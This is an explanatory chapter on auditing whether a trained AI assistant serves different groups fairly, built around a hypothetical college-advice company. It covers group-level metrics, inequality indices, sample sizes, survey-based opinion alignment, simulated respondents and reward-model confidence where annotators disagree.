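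## Checking whose preferences a trained model serves

Suppose the college-advice company trains its assistant in the standard way, and the finished assistant nearly always gives campus advice (A). To check the result, the company shows customers that advice next to financial-aid information (C), and 60% prefer the campus advice. The figure is accurate, but it combines better-off customers, who all prefer the campus advice, with low-income customers, none of whom do, and it leaves out the 25 non-users. The company will notice this only if it looks at each group separately.

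### An audit in five steps

1. Name the affected groups. The company should start from where the advice ends up, because its list of customers would never lead it to the students who hear the advice from a counsellor.
2. Choose outcomes that matter to each group. For a low-income student, these might be whether she learns what college would cost her and whether she applies for the grants she qualifies for. Her counsellor's satisfaction with the assistant is a poor substitute.
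3. Measure each group separately, including groups that supplied no training data.
4. Compare the results with a standard set in advance. If every group must get an average utility of at least 0.35, only the mixed advice (B) passes. If the minimum is 0.30, C passes too. A company that sets the minimum after seeing the results can choose one that its product already meets.
5. Repeat the audit after each update. A company that builds on another developer's model may not know when an update happens, since providers can change hosted models silently, as Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, point out.

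### Win rates, worst groups and inequality

A win rate is the share of people who prefer one system's answers to another's. It is easy to collect, but it depends on which system the first is compared with. If the company adds one sentence about grants to its campus advice, every low-income student may prefer the new version, so its win rate in that group would be 100% even though the advice would still be nearly useless to them. Win rates also don't show how much people gain. Low-income students always prefer B and C to A, but they gain 0.3 from B and 0.8 from C.

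The worst-group score is the average outcome for whichever group does worst. It is 0.10 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C. It reveals the problem with A, but only if the company has identified the right groups.

Inequality indices don't require groups, because they compare individuals. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, take several indices that economists use for incomes and apply them to how well a preference model predicts each person's choices. Two of them are:

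Gini coefficient = average difference in accuracy between two randomly drawn people / (2 × average accuracy)

Atkinson index, in its most extreme form = 1 − (lowest accuracy / average accuracy)

The Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index are both 0 if the model predicts everyone equally well. A reward model that ranks A above C predicts this choice correctly for all 45 better-off customers and none of the 30 low-income ones. Its average accuracy is 0.6, and its accuracy for two randomly drawn customers differs by 0.48 on average, so the Gini coefficient is 0.48 / 1.2 = 0.4. The Atkinson index is 1, its maximum.

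| Measure | Result for the 75 customers if the assistant gives A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overall win rate against C | 60% | Hides who loses |
| Win rate by group | 100% and 0% | Doesn't show how much anyone loses |
| Worst-group score | 0.10 | Misses groups that nobody named |
| Gini coefficient of accuracy | 0.4 | Can look low when a few people do very badly |
| Atkinson index of accuracy | 1 | A single person can determine it |

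Gowaikar and colleagues tested PickScore, a model that predicts which of two generated images a person will prefer. Among users with more than 20 test comparisons, its average accuracy was 65.4%. The Gini coefficient was only 0.08, but the gap between the best- and worst-predicted users was 92 percentage points and the Atkinson index was 0.95. It follows that the model was right only about 3% of the time for the worst-predicted user, who may have had very unusual tastes or answered carelessly.

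Some of the variation between users is due to chance. For someone with 20 comparisons and a true accuracy of 65.4%, the measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 11 points from chance alone. The observed standard deviation across users was 18 points, so chance can explain at most about a third of the variance. The gap between the best and worst users is a less reliable measure because it depends on the two most extreme results.

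An index can also improve while predictions get worse. In a test on joke ratings, Gowaikar and colleagues found that one way of rescaling people's scores gave a Gini coefficient of 0.10 for the model's errors, compared with 0.14 for simpler methods. The average squared error, however, was 0.89 instead of about 0.27, although different scales for the scores may explain part of that increase. A company should therefore report the average and the worst result alongside any index.

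Many developers couldn't calculate these indices from existing data, because several well-known preference datasets, including Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, don't record which annotator made which judgement.

### How many people each group needs

Suppose a company surveys 1,000 randomly chosen people, and 5% of them belong to a group it is worried about. That gives it 50 members. For a yes-or-no answer, the 95% margin of error is at most:

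margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

With 50 group members in the sample, the margin is about 14 percentage points. If 60% of those sampled prefer the new model, the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so the company can't tell whether most of the group prefers it. A margin of 5 points requires about 384 members. A random sample would need nearly 7,700 people to include that many, so it is usually cheaper to recruit from the group directly. The college company has only 25 non-users, so it could ask all of them and have no sampling error.

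Asking each person more questions helps less than it might seem. If 50 people make 20 judgements each, the company has 1,000 judgements, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the data are worth:

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 149 independent judgements

The margin is then about 8 points. If each person always answers the same way, as in the college example, the data provide only as much information as 50 judgements.

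The lowest score among several groups is partly bad luck. Suppose a company compares 20 groups of 50 people, and the true win rate is 60% in every group. The lowest measured win rate will still be about 47% on average. Before concluding that a group is badly served, the company should test again with new people from that group.

The same problem arises after an update. If the company surveys 384 members of a group before the update and a different 384 afterwards, the margin of error on the change is about 7 percentage points. Asking the same people to judge both versions usually gives a more precise estimate, although they may leave the panel or get used to the assistant.

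### Comparing a model with opinion surveys

Researchers can use existing surveys instead of recruiting people. They give a model a survey's multiple-choice questions and measure how far its answers are from those of each group of respondents.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, an early test of this kind. It has 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, with results for 60 demographic groups. It compares a model's answers with a group's using the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other.

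Suppose a question asks how much a college adviser should say about financial aid, with four options from "nothing" (1) to "a great deal" (4). Half of a group picks 3 and half picks 4. If the model always picks 4, half of its answers must move one step to match the group's, so the average distance is 0.5. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 3, gives 0.17, so the similarity is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. If the model always picks 1, the similarity is 0.17. A measure that ignored the order of the options would give the same score to a model that always picks 1 and a model that always picks 2.

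None of the nine models tested matched the American public well. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. All the models matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people and Mormons. The models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of these models usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, so it couldn't match any group whose members disagree. Instructing the models to answer as a member of a particular group helped only modestly.

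In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The Anthropic model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of speakers of these languages.

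Naming a country in the prompt works better than translating the prompt. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming the country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries with later GPT models, although a Western default remained.

Newer models still have this default, but the results depend on what the researcher asks them to do. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey and compared their answers with those of people in 13 countries. The table shows the average gap, on a scale from 0 to 1.

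| Model | No country named | User's country stated | Model answers as someone from there | Model predicts that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The gaps look larger than they should because the researchers compared a single answer with a whole population. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, even the best single answer has a gap of 0.4. The differences between columns are more informative. When GPT-5.4 is asked to predict a country's opinions, it comes considerably closer to them than its default answers do. Telling it where the user lives changes its answers but brings them hardly any closer to that country's opinions. An auditor should therefore test an assistant the way people will use it, because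 a model's skill at predicting what Egyptians think is weak evidence about how it treats Egyptian users.

### When the format changes the score

For *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models from 2024 and early 2025, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of the full text of the answer. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also found that a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues doesn't reliably predict its agreement on others.

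Forcing a model to choose can also create an apparent preference. An earlier study asked models to pick between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Its broad findings did not hold when Khan and colleagues added an option for indifference.

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure the problem in 12 models, using ten survey questions. For each model and question, they calculated:

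noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. For one small model, changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved its position on a map of cultural values by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. Two models refused to answer so many questions that they could not be placed on the map.

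This criticism applies more to precise rankings of models than to the general finding of a Western default. The ratio can be high simply because the models resemble each other, which makes the denominator small. All ten models with a position on the map were in the half that stresses self-expression over security. Most of the 12 models were small, though GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six of the ten questions. Averaging over many questions probably helps, since Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they changed the prompts and the order of the options. An auditor can use several wordings, reverse the options, allow "no preference", and report the whole range of scores.

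### Agreeing with a group and serving it

Even with better measurement, a group's opinions can differ from its interests. Suppose the ten low-income students who have given up on college say in a survey that advisers shouldn't spend time on financial aid. A model that gives the same answer would score well on this question, but the students would benefit more from one that told them about grants. The assistant might also answer that aid information is very important and then leave it out whenever a student asks about college.

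Santurkar and colleagues accept that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it says in ordinary conversations. They describe their test as a way to find problems and warn developers against treating it as a benchmark to maximise. A model that perfectly matched public opinion would share the public's prejudices. A developer could also raise its model's score by training on the survey questions, without changing the advice the model gives.

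Tests of behaviour come closer to what matters. Khan and colleagues had models compare cover letters from job applicants, rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. This shows which applicants a model might favour, though the models' choices also varied with the format. The company could give the college assistant questions from students with different needs and check whether each answer contains the facts that student needs. It could then follow some students to see whether they apply for aid. This would take months, and because applications also depend on parents, schools and luck, the company would need to compare these students with similar ones who didn't have the assistant.

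### Simulated respondents

A company might ask a language model to answer for people who are hard to reach. Researchers call such simulated people silicon samples. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, Argyle and colleagues showed in 2022 that GPT-3 could reproduce patterns from an American election survey when given descriptions of the respondents.

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's answers to 84 policy questions with those of a large, representative American survey. The model was more accurate and less overconfident when asked what percentage of a group would choose each option than when asked to pose as individual members. The group and the question roughly predicted the size of the error. A company could use such predictions to decide where it most needs to survey real people.

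Some evidence from 2026 models is also encouraging. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer questions from the World Values Survey. They placed each country on a map with two axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. The average country is 0.40 units from the map's centre. When the prompt named the country, the models' estimates were 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest real position. When it didn't, they were 0.49 to 0.62 units away.

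The models were worse at tracking change. Their estimates best matched survey results that were, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest ones. In the ten countries that had moved clearly in one direction, the models typically captured 45% to 68% of the movement, and naming the year hardly helped. Errors also ranged from 0.09 units for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. A simulation can therefore describe a country fairly well on average and still miss a recent change in what its people want.

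Simulated people may also be too much alike. Nguyen and Ahmad cite Abdurahman and colleagues, who found that simulated answers varied less than human ones, and Bisbee and colleagues, who found that simulated surveys matched human averages but were unreliable for statistical inference. Stereotypes are one possible cause. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, although only about 31% of Russians chose that answer. That model dates from 2023, but Wedgwood and colleagues found that newer models still had difficulty with questions about democracy and trust in institutions. They handled familiar contrasts between countries, such as religion and gender roles, better than those questions.

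A more basic problem is that researchers can check a simulation only against people who have answered a survey, and the college company has no survey answers from its non-users. A model given their low incomes would probably predict that they want financial-aid information, which is the same untested assumption as weighting by income. The company could easily simulate 10,000 non-users and report a margin of error of about one percentage point, but that margin would not show how far the model's assumptions are from what the students actually want.

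Simulated respondents seem useful for trying out a questionnaire or guessing which questions will divide people. They can't show that a missing group is well served, so the company would still have to talk to some of the group's members.

### Confidence where people disagree

An audit should also check whether the reward model is less confident about which of two responses is better when people disagree about them. Models trained on pooled preferences can do this. The standard model's predictions for the college customers were within about three points of the true 60%, so Gârbacea's argument that such models cannot distinguish agreement from an even split is too strong as a statement about the method.

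Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested how well a reward model's confidence identifies pairs of responses that divide annotators. They used two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair, and counted a pair as contested if some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. They measured performance with AUROC, which is the chance that the model is less confident about a randomly drawn contested pair than about a randomly drawn uncontested one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

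Reward models that give each response a single score had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49. The largest model tested, with 70 billion parameters, scored lowest and tended to be more confident when people disagreed. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't solve the problem. On one dataset, it made the model less confident in general, but no better at being less confident specifically where annotators disagreed. Average confidence on pairs where annotators agreed fell from 79% to 67%, while AUROC went from 0.46 to 0.44.

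Models that predict a spread of scores did better, with results between 0.55 and 0.65. The best of them did so while still predicting annotators' choices about as accurately as the standard models. But even at 0.65, the model ranks a contested pair and an uncontested one in the wrong order about a third of the time. The reward models are also two years old, and many of the disagreements were about length or formatting, so the results are weaker evidence about conflicts of interest such as the one between the college company's customers.

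The same problem affects audits that use a language model as the judge. In one of the datasets, an AI judge picked a winner about as often in contested pairs (74%) as in pairs on which people agreed (73%). When a request was vague, the judge also scored answers that covered several interpretations higher (8.5 out of 10 on average) than answers that asked the user what she meant (6.9). An AI judge might therefore penalise the college assistant for asking a student whether she wants to hear about aid, even though asking gives both groups of customers their best result.

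An audit should keep contested prompts and report them separately, with judgements from each affected group. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing these prompts from tests of general ability, which makes sense when a test needs one right answer. The company also has to test the finished assistant, because strong optimisation can make it give the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority was correctly predicted to be only 60%.
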